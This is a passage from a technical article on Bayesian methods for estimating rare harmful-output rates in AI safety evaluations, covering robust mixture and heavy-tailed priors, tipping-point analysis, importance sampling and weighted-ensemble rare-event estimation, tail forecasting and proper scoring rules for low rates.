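One proposed remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which has less influence when the data conflict with it. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, use a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom for this purpose. Replacing the safe reference's normal prior with this distribution, with the same centre and a scale of 1, brings the estimate much closer to the observed rate when failures occur. After 5/1000, the posterior mode is 0.41%, compared with 0.21% under the normal prior and an observed rate of 0.5%. After 0/1000, when the data don't conflict with the prior, the heavier tails barely change the upper limit, which is 0.051% instead of 0.047%.

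Günhan and colleagues suggest trying a Cauchy or log-F distribution for the effect between two systems. In the example where the old system fails 20% of the time, a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 lowers the new system's posterior median from 0.05% to about one in a million. That estimate is nearly right if the true rate is one in a million, but about 900 times too low if the true rate is 0.1%. The prior's heavy tail allows very large improvements, and an evaluation with no harmful outputs cannot rule them out.

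Another remedy is to discount the reference by a fixed amount. A *power prior* does this by raising the distribution from the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1, so that each earlier observation counts for less than a new one. For a normal prior, this widens the distribution without moving its centre, so the method still relies on the reference being centred in the right place. Raising the safe prior to the power 0.25 doubles its standard deviation to 2, and the upper limit after 0/1000 rises to 0.072%. Further widening barely raises the limit, which never reaches 0.08%, because a wider prior also spreads probability over much lower rates.

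### Robust mixture priors

Schmidli and colleagues proposed a more flexible remedy in 2014. A *robust mixture prior* combines two distributions, an informative one from the reference and a robust one that is much vaguer. The analyst gives the informative part a weight w, the prior probability that the reference applies. The data then update it by Bayes's theorem:

posterior odds on the reference = w/(1 − w) × (probability of the data under the informative part)/(probability of the data under the robust part).

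If the new data conflict with the reference, the reference's weight falls and the analysis borrows less from it. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the robust part's weight as how sceptical the analyst is of the reference. This down-weighting works on the harmful reference. With equal starting weights and a vague normal part with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, a clean run of 1,000 reduces the harmful part's weight to about one in a billion.

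For the safe reference, the same update moves the weight in the wrong direction. A clean run has probability 84% under the safe part and 23% under the vague normal, so the weight on the safe part rises from 50% to 79%. The next table shows the result for three robust parts, starting from equal weights each time.

| Robust part | Chance of 0/1000 under it | Weight on the safe part after 0/1000 | After 5/1000 |
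|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on the log odds, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 23% | 79% | 6% |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% | 98% | 9% |
| Uniform on p | 0.1% | 99.9% | 30% |

According to Weru and colleagues, the uniform and Jeffreys priors are standard choices for the robust part when the data are counts. When an evaluation finds no harmful outputs, both shift nearly all the weight to the safe reference, because they give high failure rates so much probability that almost any prior concentrated on low rates predicts that result better.

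A related problem, known as *Lindley's paradox*, occurs with continuous outcomes. A very vague robust part spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts every result badly, and the informative part therefore keeps its weight even when it conflicts with the data. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial of 50 control patients and a reference distribution worth 100 patients. With a nearly flat robust part, the reference kept all the weight no matter how far the new patients' results were from it.

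Analysts usually respond by giving the robust part about as much information as one observation. Ratta and colleagues show that, under extreme conflict, the chance of a false positive can then rise towards 100%. They find that a very wide robust part can work if the analyst also gives the reference a much smaller prior weight, so that the two choices offset each other. Weru and colleagues likewise found that the weight, centre, width and shape of the robust part all strongly affect the results, so reporting only "50% weight on the reference" leaves out most of the assumption.

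Adjusting the width of the normal part does not solve the problem of the safe reference. Widening it without limit would limit the safe part's weight after 0/1000 to 63%, but the other 37% would go to a distribution that favours even lower failure rates. Even with a standard deviation of 10, the mixture's upper limit is 0.050%, barely above the 0.047% from the safe prior alone.

The robust part has to represent the danger the evaluator is worried about, because a clean run cannot reveal it. If this part is a normal distribution centred on a failure rate of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 1, the upper limit after 0/1000 rises to 0.11%. The clean run still shifts weight to the safe part, from 50% to 69%, but the less safe possibility still affects the result.

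### Letting each task leave the group

With several tasks, some may resemble the reference and others may not. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, in 2016 for *basket trials*, which test one drug on several diseases. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) explains that each disease has some prior probability of belonging to a common group. If a disease belongs to the group, its log odds of response come from a normal distribution shared with the other members. If not, it gets its own prior, centred on a plausible guess for that disease, and its estimate uses no data from the other diseases.

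An AI evaluator could use the model to stop one unusual task from distorting the estimates for the rest. The model would soon separate a task with many failures from a group of safe tasks. But a task with no failures would appear to belong to the group, even if its true failure rate were ten times higher than theirs, because the weights update in the same way as in a robust mixture. The prior probability that the task belongs then matters a great deal, and according to the paper, researchers often have little or no information about it before a trial.

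Sometimes the data can help choose between borrowing information across tasks and analyzing each task separately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, fitted models of both kinds to five laboratory tasks. The researchers chose a model that shared information across tasks because it best predicted held-out observations. That comparison needs both successes and failures, because if no trial fails, any model that predicts failure rates near zero will do well.

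*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that hierarchical priors can produce estimates even for comparisons with little support, but cannot provide evidence linking parts of the data that have nothing in common. Its joint analysis of nine agent benchmarks relies on models and scaffolds (the software around a model) that appear in several of them. To create such a link, an evaluator could run at least one system on both the old tasks and the new one and see whether its failure rate changes.

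### How far the prior must move

No remedy can identify a safe reference as wrong from a clean run, so the evaluator has to report how much the decision depends on it. Suppose a developer will release the system if the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 0.1%. With the safe prior, 0/1000 gives 0.047% and the system passes. The evaluator can then move the prior until the decision changes:

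- Moving the centre from 0.012% to about 0.036% brings the upper limit to 0.1%. The decision therefore depends on the new task being less than three times as failure-prone as the easy ones.
- Widening the prior around its original centre never changes the decision.
- In a mixture with a part centred on 0.1%, the decision changes once the evaluator gives that part a prior weight of about 40%.

This is a *tipping-point analysis*. Weru and colleagues describe a version for drug trials that borrow data from adults to judge a treatment in adolescents. The researchers find the smallest weight on the adult data at which the treatment still shows a benefit, then ask whether experts would consider the two groups similar enough to justify that weight. The choice of alternatives matters, as the second item shows. An evaluator who tested only wider priors would report a robust result, although a modest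 shift in the prior's centre would reverse it.

In its draft, the FDA asks for much of this in drug trials. Sponsors should fix and justify the prior before the trial, describe every source they used or excluded, and explain how they avoided selecting favourable ones. They should simulate what happens if the prior is wrong, and report the results under priors that borrow more or less. The FDA also suggests comparing the prior's effective sample size with the size of the trial. Here, the safe prior's effective sample size at its centre is about 8,100 trials, eight times as many as the evaluator ran.

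*bayprior* (2026) can automate part of the report. It offers conflict checks and robust, sceptical and power priors, and it can export the posterior for the heterogeneity among earlier trials, so that reviewers see how much variation the borrowing assumed. Its example of a robust prior gives the vague part a weight of 20%. If the vague part is the normal above, 0/1000 would raise the safe part's weight from 80% to 94%. The report should give the prior and posterior weights together, since a rise after a clean run may look like confirmation of the reference. An evaluator who cannot defend any single prior could use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior that fits the stated beliefs.

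### When borrowing pays

If the reference distribution does apply, ignoring it means running more trials than necessary. In the safe example, 1,000 trials with no harmful outputs give an upper limit of 0.047% with the prior. Reaching the same limit without a prior would take about 6,300 such trials. For an agent task that takes hours or needs an expert to score it, this difference could determine whether the evaluation is feasible.

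In the secukinumab trial, a good reference distribution made the estimate more precise. One of the six placebo patients responded, the most likely result under the prior based on earlier trials. With that prior, the 95% interval for the response rate is about 14% to 37%, compared with about 4% to 58% under a uniform prior. A mixture that began with equal weights on the reference and a uniform prior would end with about 70% of its weight on the reference. If four of the six had responded, that share would have been 23%. Responses were common enough that the data could have contradicted the reference as well as supported it.

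*HSPR* gives a similar reason to borrow information across tasks in AI evaluation. The full version of SWE-bench has about eight tasks for each pattern of earlier successes and failures, so one result helps predict several others. A smaller, human-checked version has 426 patterns among 500 tasks, so one result helps predict few others. Borrowing helped more on the full version.

Weru and colleagues measured how similar the old and new data must be for borrowing to help. They simulated trials with 20 patients per arm and borrowed from 15 earlier control patients, using equal weights in the mixture. Without borrowing, the trial had a 2.5% chance of a false positive and a 75% chance of detecting a real effect. When the earlier and current controls differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome, borrowing kept the false-positive rate below 2.4% and raised the chance of detection by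 up to 9.8 percentage points. When the difference could be as large as 0.5 standard deviations, the false-positive rate reached 5.2%, and borrowing raised the chance of detection by at most 0.8 percentage points over a test allowed the same false-positive rate.

The FDA notes that borrowing from randomised comparisons usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing from a single treatment group. For AI evaluations, this favours borrowing the odds ratio between two systems from tasks on which both ran, since a change in difficulty that affects both equally can alter each failure rate but leave the ratio intact. This approach still assumes that the ratio holds on the new task, but the ratio can change direction, as the scenarios with Mistral-Large show.

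## Where could a reference distribution from similar tasks come from?

Borrowing from a reference distribution saves trials only if the distribution comes from tasks like the new one, and few failure rates have been measured for rare harms. The safe prior in the last section was centred on one failure in 8,100 trials. An evaluator would need about 81,000 trials on a single prompt to expect ten failures at that rate, and the estimate would still have a standard error of about a third of its value. Sixty such prompts would take nearly five million trials. Several recent methods reduce the number of trials needed.

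### Counting the same thing

Rates belong in one reference distribution only if the evaluators counted the same thing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks, which are attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards, on three open-weight models. Attacks in low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when the researchers scored responses by matching keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model applied a published rubric. The odds differ by a factor of about 860, more than the factor of 250 at the edge of the 2.82 prior's 95% range. A prior built from rates scored both ways would mostly reflect the difference between the scoring methods.

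Failure rates also depend on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. A rate per prompt after several attempts therefore can't go into the same distribution as a rate per output.

### Measuring low rates on single prompts

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single output per prompt misses. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful output for 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B for 17.9%.

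To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, they used *importance sampling*. They sampled from a modified, less safe version of the model, in which harmful outputs are common, and weighted each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 5% of the modified model's outputs are harmful, and each of those is a thousand times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is 0.005%. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful outputs 95% of the time.

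The method needs access to the model's weights, and its accuracy is uncertain at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues checked its accuracy only on requests that produced at least one harmful output in 10,000 direct samples. The other requests had no measured rate to compare against, and they made up 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

A method from May 2026 also uses a less safety-trained variant. It blends the two models' predictions in different proportions, measures how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolates to the original model. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the blending proportion. Among requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, the method identified those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 samples, and matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. But sorting prompts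 into two groups is easier than estimating their compliance rates, and building a prior requires the rates. The linear trend is also only empirical and may not hold for other models.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It generates many responses at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they look to become harmful. It then copies responses in groups with few, drops some from groups with many, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if two responses carry 1% of the total weight and the method turns them into 50, each copy carries 0.02%. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished responses that are harmful. This estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen,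 but poor groups make it less precise.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text at a rate of about 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, two of the better versions of the method averaged 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs. These averages match the reference rate more closely than the data can support, because that rate came from only 13 events in about a million direct samples. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself, and the two versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The larger improvement was that only about 3% and 6% of their runs returned zero, compared with the 84% expected from direct sampling.

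On Llama-3.1-8B, the method had smaller errors than importance sampling in three categories of harm, but two of the rates were above 2%, where 1,024 direct samples would have been about as precise. The method has an advantage when the scoring rule changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text after a run and reused the same samples, importance sampling gave an estimate that was off by 58%, while three versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 2%. An evaluator could use the method to rescore old results before pooling them with new ones.

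### Repeated runs and separate priors

When failures are more common, ordinary repeated runs can supply the rates. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended a 2025 workshop paper led by Rachel Longjohn that estimates a separate rate for each prompt. In one test, they ran GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts and gave each prompt's refusal rate a Jeffreys prior. The model refused most prompts more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time, a weakness that an average over prompts would hide.

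They also used the posteriors to choose which prompt to run next. This saved few samples when they were estimating how many prompts had a refusal rate above 95%, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of the samples.

Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, so the result on one does not affect the estimate for another. This works when each prompt has many failures, but not when almost none do. Suppose 100 prompts each have 50 trials and no failures. A separate Jeffreys prior for each prompt adds half a failure 100 times, so the average estimated failure rate is 0.98%. With one Jeffreys prior for all 5,000 trials, it is 0.01%. A distribution shared by the prompts and fitted to data would remove the need to choose between these extremes, but Kher and colleagues leave such a model to future work.

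### Fitting a centre and a width

Suppose an evaluator has measured a system's failure rate on each of 60 prompts similar to those in the new test. The evaluator could convert these rates to log odds, then use their mean as the prior's centre and their standard deviation as its width, though both need some care.

Measurement error makes the rates look more spread out than they are. A rate based on r events has a standard error of about 1/√r in log odds, so with four events per prompt the error adds 0.25 to the variance. If the observed standard deviation is 1.6, the true one is about 1.5.

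Prompts with no events have observed log odds of minus infinity, and dropping them makes the centre of the distribution too high. Adding 0.5 to the counts places every prompt with 0/10,000 at −9.9, whether its true rate is one in 20,000 or one in a billion. It is better to fit the counts directly, with a binomial likelihood for each prompt and a normal distribution for the log odds across prompts. This model is similar to the binomial-normal model, but has one arm. If the rates come from importance sampling or a weighted ensemble, the model must use each estimate and its uncertainty instead of a count.

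### The upper tail

A normal curve may fit most prompts well but miss the few that cause most of the harm. With a centre of −9 and a width of 1.5, a normal curve implies that about one prompt in 600 has a failure rate above 1%. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale implies one in 47. A sample of 60 prompts would contain, on average, about 0.1 such prompts under the normal curve and 1.3 under the Student t, so a sample of that size can rarely show which curve is right.

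*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied this tail directly. Its method uses a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among many thousands. It transforms each sampled prompt's failure rate p to −log(−log p) and fits a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of how many prompts it takes to find one that high. The paper justifies the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

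Suppose the highest rate is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The line predicts that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the highest rate would be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

The main test covered requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest rate 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, that rose to 86%. A normal curve fitted to all the transformed rates did worse, underestimating the highest rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The tail method also worked when forecasting for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample contained.

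This is only indirect evidence against a normal prior on the log odds, because Jones and colleagues fitted their normal curve on a different scale. Most of their rates were also probabilities of one fixed harmful answer, which take little compute to estimate but are lower than the probability of any harmful answer. Still, the result is a reason to check the highest rates separately instead of relying on a good fit in the middle of the distribution. The forecasts also assume future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, so they cannot justify using a reference distribution from a different kind of task.

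### Prompts, tasks and models

The right width depends on what is new in the next evaluation. New wording alone can change the failure rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, without trying to attack the tested model. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Results also vary widely between models. After 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful output ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

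An analyst can separate these sources of variation by modeling the log odds as a sum of terms for the task, the prompt within the task and the model. The variances add, so if the standard deviations are 1 across tasks, 2 across prompts within a task and 0.7 across models, the log odds for a new prompt on a new task with a new model have a standard deviation of 2.3. A prior based only on prompts from one task would leave out the task and model terms. Estimating those terms requires many tasks and many models, and adding prompts does not help.

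The prior's centre also changes when the question is about a task's average failure rate, which is what a test with many different prompts measures. If the log odds of failure vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and failures are rare, the average rate is about seven times the median prompt's rate. A prior centred on the median prompt's rate would therefore be too low by a factor of about seven. In the last section's example, a threefold error was enough to change the release decision.

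### Scoring the estimates

To choose between a fitted prior, a generic one and a continuity correction, an evaluator can test them on prompts whose rates are already well measured. This requires a penalty for wrong estimates. Common penalties for rare events use logarithms or ratios, and become infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed one in July 2026 that stays finite. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

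∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Multiplying the result by q^(α−2) makes the penalty for an error of a given factor nearly the same for common and rare events. At α = 1.5, tenfold underestimates and overestimates receive the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty is 6.7 for the underestimate and 1.4 for the overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest values between 1.7 and 2.2 for product safety and between 3 and 6 for catastrophic risks.

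The next table applies the penalty to estimates after 0/1000, with ε set to one in 10 billion. The Bayesian estimates are posterior medians.

| Method | Estimate | Penalty if the true rate is 0.1%: α = 1.5, α = 2 | Penalty if it is 0.01%: α = 1.5, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 6,300, 10 million | 2,000, 1 million |
| 0.5 correction | 0.05% | 0.24, 0.31 | 1.4, 0.81 |
| Normal, centre 0, s = 2.82 | 0.07% | 0.09, 0.10 | 1.9, 1.0 |
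| Normal, centre 0, s = 10 | 0.0006% | 23, 170 | 4.9, 14 |
| Safe reference, centre −9, s = 1 | 0.011% | 2.7, 6.0 | under 0.01, under 0.01 |

The safe reference is by far the best method if the true rate is 0.01%, but much worse than the correction if it is 0.1%. The evaluator therefore has to average the penalty over true rates like those expected on the new task. For a full comparison, the evaluator would simulate many runs of 1,000 trials at the measured rate of each held-out prompt and include the runs with events.

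The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on ε. At a true rate of 0.1% and α = 1.5, raising ε a hundredfold cuts maximum likelihood's penalty from about 6,300 to 630. The choice of α also affects which summary of a posterior does best. Parulekar and Liu note that the true rate always has the lowest penalty, but an analyst who does not know it has to minimise the expected penalty, and the factor q^(α−2) changes which estimate does that. With a uniform prior and a result of 0/1000, the best estimate is about 0.05% at α = 1.5, 0.1% at α = 2 and 0.2% at α = 3. A comparison should therefore give each method the summary that suits the chosen α, or it may penalise a good prior for a poor choice of summary.

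Parulekar and Liu used the rule to compare sampling methods, not priors. They estimated how often models with one, two or four layers produced particular next words or word fragments, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At α = 1.5, their new method had the lowest penalty on two of the three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better.

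The rule scores failure rates rather than odds ratios, so an evaluator would need an old system with a well-known failure rate to test the 2.82 prior with it. The evaluator could then convert each estimated odds ratio into a failure rate for the new system.

### Testing on held-out tasks

A test of the prior should hold out whatever will be new when evaluators use it. Angell and colleagues measured rates for 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, and a random 30% of the rewordings reliably predicted the highest rates among the rest. But if they split the rewordings without keeping each request's together, as their description suggests, nearly every request had some in both parts, so they tested predictions only for new wordings of familiar requests. An evaluator should hold out whole tasks if the prior is meant for new tasks, and whole models if it is meant for a new model.

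Runs with no harmful outputs need a separate check because the prior matters most for them. The evaluator can simulate runs of 1,000 trials at each held-out task's measured rate, keep the runs with no harmful outputs, and count how often the prior's 95% upper limit falls below the true rate. With a few dozen tasks, this check can reveal only large errors. Suppose the evaluator draws one new rate from each of 20 held-out tasks, and the prior's 95% limits cover only 80% of such rates. The evaluator would still have a 7% chance of seeing at most one miss, which would look like good calibration.

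These studies supply parts of this procedure, but none fits a distribution to measured harm rates and uses it as the prior for a later run with no harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues predict new rates from the measured ones without fitting a curve. Jones and colleagues fit only the tail, and Kher and colleagues keep a separate, fixed prior for each prompt. Kher and colleagues also cite work by Hsu and Shekhar (2026) that uses earlier models' results to evaluate a new one with fewer tests. That method does not account for one prompt giving different outcomes on repeated runs, which is the variation that rare failures depend on.
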